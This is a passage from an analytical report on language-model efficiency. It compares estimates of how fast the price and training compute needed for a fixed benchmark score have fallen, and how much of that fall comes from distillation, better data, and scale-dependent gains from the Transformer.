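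Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with versions that received further training. The base models were already close to the upper boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. Further training therefore improves how a model uses its knowledge much more than it adds to that knowledge. This is consistent with the limited gains in science that DeepSeek's smallest student model made from training on R1's reasoning.

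### Written reasoning and search

Part of the improvement in small models depends on letting them write out intermediate steps. Li tested 30 models with and without this step-by-step writing. It raised accuracy on the factual questions for 18 of them, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points. Since a tenfold increase in size adds 16 points, writing out steps helped about as much as making the model 40% larger. The effect ranged from a gain of 17 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a loss Li attributes largely to more frequent refusals.

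The gains were largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the hardest tier. Writing seems to help a model find a fact that it has stored but can't produce at once, but it can't supply a fact the model hasn't stored. Li's comparison covers only recall, so it doesn't measure how much of its mathematical ability a small model would keep without written steps.

Search gets around the limit on facts more completely, because a model that can look up a founding year doesn't need to store it. Earlier work that Li cites found that retrieval succeeds on obscure facts that models fail to recall. A 4-billion-parameter model that reads 10,000 tokens of search results uses about 8 × 10¹³ operations, the same as a 400-billion-parameter model writing a 100-token answer from memory. The small model needs a hundredth of the hardware memory, but the user has to wait for the search.

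With internet access, model size may soon matter little for looking up single facts. Search works less well when a task requires many facts at once and the model can't identify which are relevant. For example, a model assisting a doctor may not search for a rare disease if it has no stored knowledge of it. Benchmarks that allow search measure the model and its tools together, so a small model's good score on them doesn't show that the knowledge now fits into fewer parameters.

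## How fast the price and training compute of a given score have fallen

Shrinking a model makes it cheaper to run, but the price of a token also depends on hardware, competition and profit margins. Studies that count the whole cost of an answer find that the price of a given score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. Studies of the price per token find falls of 1.7-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the period, the test and the method. Estimates of the fall in training compute range from about 6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because the higher ones include small models that learned from a large one but leave out the compute used to train the large one.

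### How a fixed-score price curve works

To build a price curve, a researcher picks a score, such as GPT-4's on a particular benchmark, and at each date finds the cheapest model on sale that reaches it. Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output), so the researcher has to combine the two prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) counts three input tokens for every output token. GPT-4 at first cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, which gives a combined price of $37.50 per million tokens.

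Roughly, the price of a token breaks down as

price per token ≈ 2N × (cost per operation / utilization) × markup

where N is the number of active parameters, utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the serving software achieves, and markup is the ratio of price to cost. A smaller model lowers N. Better chips lower the cost per operation, better software raises utilization, and competition reduces the markup.

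The price of using a model can fall while the model stays the same. In Epoch AI's price study, the price of GPT-3 fell from $60 to $20 per million tokens between November 2021 and September 2022, and that of Llama 2-7B fell from 20 cents to 13 between December 2023 and April 2024. By September 2024, the 3.2-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored at least as high as GPT-3 on MMLU and cost 8 cents per million tokens, 750 times less than GPT-3's first price. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 55 times as many. If price is proportional to size, shrinking the model accounts for a factor of 55, or about 60% of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

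More efficient serving of models may account for a good part of the rest. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips to serve agentic work (tasks in which a model takes many steps by itself) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The same amount of compute could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much work. Some of that gain may have come from better memory and faster connections between chips rather than from software.

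Two models with the same score on one test can also differ widely on others. GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model that OpenAI released in July 2026, costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, which was the company's flagship eleven weeks earlier. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both. On a test of recall from long texts, however, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. A price curve would therefore show a fivefold drop in eleven weeks on some benchmarks and no drop from this release on others.

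### Token prices up to early 2025

Epoch AI's price study found that the price of a fixed score fell 9- to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* places these falls between April 2023 and March 2025 and attributes them to a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, fell 40-fold a year. The table lists each model that set a new lowest price for that score and its share of the total fall, measured on a logarithmic scale.

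| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | – |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 16% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 16% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 43% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 23% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 1% |

Two releases less than ten weeks apart accounted for two thirds of the fall, and the price hardly changed over the next seven months. The study dates most prices by the model's release, so a later price cut can appear too early. The first and last prices alone give a rate of 27-fold a year. The 40-fold figure comes from a line fitted through all six points, and that line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

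The exact threshold also matters. It is GPT-4's score of 33%, on a test where guessing gives 25%, and Claude 3 Haiku matched it exactly. If Haiku had scored one point lower, the price would have stayed at $6 until mid-April 2024, and the largest single step would have accounted for a third of the fall instead of 43%.

The 900-fold rate, for matching GPT-4o's score on the same test, is based on even less data, with only four models within seven months. Their prices fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents, and the 900-fold figure is the fitted trend converted to a yearly rate. At the other end of the range, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU fell from $2 to 7 cents in 19 months, or about 9-fold a year. The first model to reach a score is usually an expensive flagship, so prices tend to fall fastest in the first months. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines were the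 most recent and might not persist.

The study's curves also share many models. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, provides the final price in 9 of the 21 curves, so an unusually low price or an inflated score for it would make all nine steeper.

### Counting every token in the answer

A reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive to use. Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, for half a cent. A newer model charges $1 per million but uses 10,000 tokens to answer the same question, for one cent. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the cost of the answer has doubled. The problem is worse on harder tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible in large part because models learn to use longer outputs well.

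Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest prices any provider charged, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, and fitted

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(q / (1 − q)) + β₂ × t

where q is the score and t the date. β₂ gives the change in cost over time at a fixed score. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals. The mathematics test is a mock version of the AIME, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems.

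| Test | All models | Open models | Open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | – | – |

The second column is meant to remove profit margins. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The third column divides by 1.43 because Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware of a given speed gets 30% cheaper each year. Their source is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean dividing by 1.3 instead, giving 3.5 and 3.6. Either way, smaller models, better methods and better serving software are left to account for a roughly threefold yearly fall.

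On a logarithmic scale, this remainder is 70% of the total fall on GPQA Diamond and 48% on the mathematics test. If serving improved 1.8-fold a year here, as Epoch AI's later figures suggest, smaller and better models would account for only about 35% and 25%. The threefold figure also applies only to models that were good value when they appeared. Across all open models in the sample, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, and the interval around that estimate includes a rise. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had other aims, such as speed.

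The cost of reaching a score in the top band of GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. In the middle band, from 40% to 60%, the cost dropped suddenly once among closed models but not among open ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this drop to price competition. A technical breakthrough would probably have reached open models as well.

Gundlach and colleagues say they found slower price falls than Epoch AI partly because they counted tokens. But this can't explain much of Epoch AI's high rates, because none of the models that set a price record in Epoch AI's study was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's shorter records and earlier period probably matter more.

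Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Among models that were good value, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of the run fixed. On the other two tests, most of the improvement remained.

### An index for the whole market

Zhu's index covers list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 across the market for text and code models, including those that were never the cheapest. A statistical agency would normally follow each product's own price, and on that basis token prices fell about 7% a year. This misses most of the improvement, because AI companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore fits

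log p = α + β × θ + δ_t

where p is the posted price, θ is a capability score estimated from 64 benchmarks, β is the extra price that buyers face for more capability, and δ_t is the price level in month t for a model of fixed capability. By this measure prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. A 40% fall is a factor of 1.7. The average posted price actually rose slightly, so the whole decline comes from the growing capability of the models on sale.

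Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Starting the series one month later, after the February drop, lowers the yearly rate of decline from 40% to 35%. Adding August 2026 raises it to 52%, but Zhu's price source changed that month, and models priced in both July and August had a median price change of zero.

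Test questions may have leaked into training data, which makes the rate even less certain. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the rate dropped to 29% and its interval included zero. The ranking of the models stayed almost the same, but the index also depends on how far apart the models are.

Zhu's rate is much lower than the others partly because it averages over the market instead of following the cheapest model. But the lowest prices in Zhu's data didn't fall quickly either. The lowest price for a model above the median capability of January 2025 fell 1.6-fold a year, and above the 75th percentile 2.3-fold. These rates are similar to the 1.7-fold rate in Gundlach and colleagues' lowest band. Prices seem to have little room left to fall once cheap models have been able to reach a score for a while. The measured rate also depends on which models are included.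 For 56 models with usage data in 2025, the same kind of index fell 7-fold in a year, or 21-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the most-used models.

In November 2026, Zhu withdrew a result on the price per completed task that had appeared in the first version of the index. The result's token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The revised estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the price, so they don't contradict a separate report by Emberson and Roodman, two researchers at Epoch AI. According to Zhu's summary, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reached each level of performance, and found that the cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI gave the same rate in September 2026. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the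 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's report.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Training compute raises a further difficulty because people use the same term for two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a score that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable model a developer can afford to train. Catch-up progress is easy to observe, since it requires only scores, dates and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well older methods would have done with today's compute, and nobody has tried running them at full scale.

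Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, approach the second question with a simple model:

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

Here k is the number of points gained from ten times more compute, and b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb points a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(Δb / k) a year. They put this factor at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. The range is wide because they had to estimate k from only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. If b rises by 8 points a year, for example, the factor is 40 with k = 5, 6.3 with k = 10, and 2.5 with k = 20.

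Catch-up estimates are higher. Between 2023 and 2025, the least training compute used to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (an average of ten benchmarks) fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year across score levels, based on Epoch AI's compute figures. An average weighted toward levels with more data is close to 60-fold a year. Individual levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so neither summary is precise.

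Distillation inflates catch-up rates because they leave out the teacher's compute. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, on 18 trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Seven months later it released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3.3 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens using 7 × 10²³ operations. The newer model scores higher with its reasoning mode on. Training compute fell elevenfold in seven months, or roughly 50-fold a year.

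But Alibaba trained several smaller Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the output of larger ones. The largest of these teachers has 22 billion active parameters and took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Teacher and student together took 5.5 × 10²⁴, only 1.4 times less than Qwen2.5-72B. Counting all of the teacher's compute toward one student overstates what the student required, since the teacher has other uses. Still, training the student did not improve the teacher, which remained Alibaba's best model of that generation. A developer trying to surpass the best existing model has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

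Reasoning also raises catch-up rates, because a model that writes out its steps scores higher but uses more compute when it runs. This may explain why the catch-up estimates seem to conflict with the leaderboard results of Zhang and colleagues. They found that newer models clearly exceeded the old limit for their training compute only in hard mathematics, but a 16-fold yearly gain on every kind of task would have shown up on the other five benchmarks too.

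### How much of the fall is distillation?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposes that distillation mainly explains the threefold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues found after their adjustments. Byrnes argues largely by elimination, estimating that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training less than ten times more efficient, excluding the switch to the Transformer (the network design that nearly all language models use) and the Chinchilla correction. Mixture-of-experts designs account for a factor of 2 or 3, five other well-known components for less than 1.5 together, and later techniques for perhaps 2. Together, these gains amount to about 30% a year. Software optimizations can't sustain a threefold yearly fall either, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a weight needs at least one bit.

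This leaves training data, especially text written by larger models. As the best models improve, the small models distilled from them also improve and pass scores that used to require a larger model.

Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, checks the overall account against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy. Training a nanochat model to match GPT-2 costs $73, while training GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 in 2019. The cost thus fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better algorithms 5-fold, optimizations 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show that the account is possible but don't measure the effect of each cause.

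A commenter on the post objects that distillation brings a large gain only once, and that after a company starts to distil its small models, they improve at the same rate as its large ones. Byrnes replies with an example in which Alice distils an older model into one with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils a better, newer model into one with 40 billion. The two distilled models may get the same score, because Bob's better starting model makes up for the smaller size of his distilled one.

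The reply is right about price at a fixed score. That price can keep falling even if the gap between small and large models stays constant, as long as both improve. But the reply also implies that distillation passes on progress made elsewhere. If the best models stopped improving, the students would soon run out of better teachers. Busbridge and colleagues' experiments with the capacity gap also showed that a better teacher doesn't help every student.

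Another commenter points out that Gopher matched the HellaSwag score of two families of open models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute and no distillation. Byrnes suspects that Gopher had better training text, since DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of books and the other two had about 100 gigabytes. If so, the case supports the emphasis on data but weakens the claim about distillation, because the tenfold gain came from ordinary text. The same commenter lists many techniques in recent open models that the experiments behind Byrnes's estimate didn't cover, including an optimizer called Muon that may be worth a factor of 2 by itself.

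How much credit distillation gets also depends on definitions. A commenter argues that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks it. When DeepSeek trained small models on R1's solutions, reinforcement learning produced the skill and distillation transferred it, so the improvement could be credited to either.

The evidence that distillation contributes to the fall is stronger from 2025 on. In the Tsinghua team's data, which run mostly through 2024, compression seldom raised a model's density. Since then, DeepSeek has had more success with distilled models, and several of the models behind the drops in Zhu's index are small versions of a new flagship, as Byrnes's explanation predicts. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trained GPT-5 nano, so part of the improvement may come from longer training or better data.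 Distillation probably accounts for a large share of the recent fall, but no one has measured whether it's more than half.

### The estimates side by side

In the table, the share due to smaller models is calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimate | Held fixed | Period | Fall per year | Share plausibly due to smaller models | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | Score on one benchmark | Mostly 2023 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold | About 60% for GPT-3's level, otherwise unknown | A few releases |
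| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark, counting all tokens | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold; 3-fold after adjustments | 25 to 70% | Fitted as steady, with one sudden drop |
| Epoch AI, cost of tasks | Level of performance | Since 2023 | 13-fold | Unknown | Average rate only |
| Zhu | Capability score, averaged over the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | Unknown, since many sizes are secret | Half in two months, none in 2026 |
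| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability score, counting training compute | Up to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Small, since the main estimate leaves out distilled models | Average rate only |
| Catch-up in training compute | Score on an index | 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Large, with the teacher's compute left out | Very uneven across scores |

Most prices change only when a new model comes out, so a year of small improvements can reach customers on a single day. The price records therefore show that buyers experience progress in jumps, but they are poor evidence about whether the research behind it also advances in jumps.

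## Whether efficiency gains come from many small advances or a few large ones

Experiments suggest that the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text brought most of the fall, between 2012 and 2023, in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Both changes saved more compute as training runs grew, so a few inventions could produce years of fairly smooth progress. Better training data also seems to have contributed a great deal, but the experiments that measure its effect used very small models.

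### An average rate and its possible causes

Most discussions start from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which parameters and training tokens become more effective every year:

N_eff = N × e^(a × t)

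D_eff = D × e^(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are rates estimated from the data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the effective compute of a model of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of text grows by a factor of e^(a + b) a year. Researchers call this a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed for the same performance.

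Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Extending this estimate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, but they caution that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models in their data.

Because this equation assumes a constant rate, it could obscure even a single large jump. If efficiency stood still for five years, rose 1,000-fold overnight, and then stood still for another five, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency would still account for 75% of the variation, given models spread evenly over the decade. The line would also give a halving time of 8 months, the same as the published estimate.

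Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by allowing one rate of progress before a cutoff year and another after it, trying every year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the cutoff only when it was set at the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. They didn't consider this strong evidence of a speedup, and the test could easily have missed smaller changes.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also points out that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on the quality of their methods, which the regression doesn't directly measure. The regression overestimates the contribution of compute if developers with better methods also train larger models, and underestimates it if better methods let them use less compute. In a 2026 Epoch AI post, a researcher who co-wrote the 2024 study accepts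 that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Replacing the parts one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find out which inventions produced the gain. Gundlach also led the study of benchmark costs, *The Price of Progress*. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of only 0.5%.

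The table gives the results from their 2026 revision. Normalization keeps the signals inside the network in a stable range, and the optimizer is the rule that turns errors into parameter updates.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
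| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simplified normalization (RMSNorm) | Standard layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | below 1.05 |

The gains from individual changes don't multiply. If they did, reverting everything except the optimizer to its 2017 version would have made the model 3.55 times less efficient, but the model became only 1.33 times less efficient. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The researchers suspect that the old components worked better with one another than any of them does inside a modern network.

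They found the same when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains claimed in a decade of papers will therefore overestimate progress. The overestimate is probably even larger because the papers that introduced these components reported bigger gains than later comparisons found.

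Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, and the regression's 22,000 is about 290 times that.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Most of the missing gain may come from the switch to the Transformer, which saves far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and has to summarize everything it has read in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer can look back at every earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute C:

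loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with 2017 components and 0.093 for the modern one. The newer components hardly changed how fast loss falls with compute, whereas the switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed it a lot. Setting the losses of the LSTM and the modern Transformer equal gives the factor by which the LSTM needs more compute:

gain = constant × C^(0.093 / 0.067 − 1) = constant × C^0.39

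Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. This efficiency gain is scale-dependent, meaning its size changes with the amount of training compute.

The gain from better balancing model size and training text also grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than measuring it in experiments. Assuming that the Chinchilla law is right, they worked out how much compute a developer wastes by following the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues to put most new compute into model size. According to their formula, the better balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²².

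At larger scales, the formula probably overstates what developers gained, because they hadn't followed the old advice strictly. For GPT-3's training compute, the formula assumes a model with about 510 billion parameters, but OpenAI built one with 175 billion. The same law implies that a better balance would have cut compute by a factor of three for the actual GPT-3 and by a factor of eleven for the hypothetical larger model.

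### The concentration of the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of the compute frontier in 2023. The shares in the table are logarithmic, so the Transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Balance between size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
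| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain. The record is therefore far more concentrated than the invented staircase, at 50%.

The total is very uncertain. The first version of the paper put it at 6,930. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still match the results at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer's share is more stable, ranging from 63% to 78% under the same changes if the other two factors stay the same.

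These results rest on three days of final experiments on eight graphics processors. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves have to hold over another five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues admit that LSTMs might scale better with more of the careful tuning that many research groups gave Transformers over several years. Their texts were also only 128 tokens long. This may understate the Transformer's advantage, since looking back at earlier tokens should help more in longer texts.

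Gundlach and colleagues also compare gains over different periods. They compare their 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 with the regression's 22,000-fold gain, and conclude that only a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. But Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold figure covers only 2014 to 2023. At their rate, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 28 unexplained. It is easier to compare the yearly gains, which are 2.1-fold in the experiments and 2.8-fold in the regression.

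The two studies differ much more on the Transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 (with an interval from 3.3 to 46), or about 20% of all progress. In the equation they used for this estimate, the Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, which makes its advantage almost the same at every scale. If the Transformer actually had a steeper scaling curve, that benefit would show up mostly as general progress over time. They also tried equations with different or changing exponents, which predicted the data nearly as well, so their data can't rule out the larger estimate.

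Mixture-of-experts designs could make efficiency gains less concentrated in the Transformer. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organization Forethought, cites two papers on how much these designs improve efficiency. One puts the gain at 7-fold for 10²² operations and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰, and both found that it grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant factor of 2. With a factor of 7 instead, the Transformer's share would fall from 72% to 63%, while the combined share of all scale-dependent gains would rise to 97%. Gains can therefore depend heavily on scale without coming from a single invention.

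### Few inventions, gradual gains

Even when most efficiency gains come from a few inventions, progress doesn't have to look like a jump, because an invention whose value grows with compute produces gains over many years. Forethought, using the first version of the experiments, estimates the Transformer's advantage at about 6-fold for 10¹⁵ operations, 28-fold for 10¹⁷ and 91-fold for the compute used to train the original Transformer in 2017. The Transformer thus raised efficiency immediately when developers switched to it, and made efficiency grow faster afterwards because its advantage increased as they used more compute.

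Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in their training compute, which grows exponentially. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year. (With the exponent above, compute growth of 3.5-fold a year would produce this rate, since 3.5^0.39 = 1.63.) Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so their efficiency doesn't grow. The models involve no new inventions after the first year, but a researcher who uses LSTMs as the baseline would measure exponential progress.

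Any rate of efficiency progress therefore depends on the baseline and the amount of compute. Forethought calculates from the first version that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did historically, but only every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. The Transformer accounts for almost all of the gain in the slower case too, so without it, efficiency at a fixed scale would have doubled far less often than every 13 months.

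*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an earlier study of image recognition, found that the rate depends on the reference point. It reports that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Harder targets require more compute, so gains that grow with scale could produce this pattern. But few models reach the hardest target, so the rate measured there is unreliable.

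Existing data on language models can't settle this question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates that training efficiency improves 6-fold each year, notes that its starting models cover too few orders of magnitude of compute to test whether the gains depend on scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the consequences with two equations. Researchers usually assume that

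capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In the second equation, better methods help only while A is smaller than T. If compute stops growing at T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. According to the paper, the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues conclusively refute the usual model. That claim seems too strong for results that depend on such a long extrapolation, though the small-scale runs alone show that the Transformer's advantage isn't constant.

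### How much better data contributes

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data and left it out of their 3,360-fold total, but other researchers think data explains most of the recent progress. In Epoch AI's 2026 post, the author's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year once training after the pretraining stage is included. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that changes in design could account for such fast progress. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different.

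Over the same period, developers moved from mostly raw web pages to heavily filtered and often model-written text, chosen to suit the tasks they want models to do. They spent billions of dollars on this text. Supporters of this view cite Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 with almost the same design. But Qwen3 also had about 18 times as much training text, so part of the improvement came from more compute, and the smaller Qwen3 models were trained with larger teacher models.

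In an experiment published in September 2026, two researchers separated the effects of data and methods more cleanly. They took one open training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the 2019 text, while the newest recipe gave 3.7 over the 2019 recipe. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

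These gains overlap too. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 improved efficiency only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The authors describe the effects of data and recipes as mostly independent because the sum of the two explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. A sum can predict scores well even when the compute-equivalent gains don't multiply, since scores don't increase linearly with compute.

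The experiment contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less than it first appears to. It leaves out the two largest changes they found, because its oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a Transformer, and because it used the best model size for each budget. Both projects also found that newer Transformer components brought only modest gains.

Their estimates for data do differ. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a factor of 3, based on studies in which most older web collections differed by no more than that, while the 2026 experiment found 12. Well-chosen text probably improves benchmark scores more than it improves loss, particularly when developers choose it with such tests in mind. If a factor of 12 also applied at 1.3 × 10²² operations and multiplied with the other gains, the Transformer's share of the total would fall from 72% to 55%. The gains would still be concentrated in a few advances,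 but data would account for almost a quarter of the total.

The full factor of 12 probably does not apply to large models. These can absorb more poor text than small models, which have little capacity to waste on it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which the developer must then repeat many times. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps when compute is limited but becomes harmful with enough of it. Gains from better data might therefore shrink with scale while the Transformer's advantage grows.

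But scale-dependent gains can't explain progress when compute hardly grows. Epoch AI notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. Gundlach and colleagues' study ends in 2023, before reasoning models, so it doesn't measure what drove that later progress.

### Whether data gains arrive smoothly

Better data could bring steadier progress than new network designs, because a developer can add sources and improve filters one at a time. The 2026 experiment doesn't show that this happened, because it compares one collection per year and each differs from the last in many ways. Progress was also uneven, as models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse on these benchmarks than those trained on the older web pages used for 2019.

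Training on text written by a stronger model can produce larger single gains. DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. A developer who switches from ordinary text to such a teacher improves training efficiency about 30-fold in one step. As with the small Qwen3 models, Epoch AI's 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

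After the switch, the quality of the data depends partly on the teacher. A company that trains a much better teacher can improve the text for all its students in the same month, as DeepSeek did with R1. Between such releases, developers can make gradual gains by writing better prompts and discarding wrong answers. Progress may look smoother across the whole industry because companies train better teachers at different times. The 2026 experiment left out methods for producing synthetic data, so its results don't show how much of the recent gain came in jumps from better teachers.

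## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

A model's loss falls smoothly as its size and training compute grow, but its score on a particular task may stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then climb steeply. If such jumps are real, tests on small models won't reveal what larger ones can do, and some abilities may require a minimum model size that no method of shrinking can get below. Many of the reported jumps come from how researchers scored the answers. Some thresholds remain under other scoring rules, but they depend on training data and luck as well as size.

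### The claim of emergent abilities

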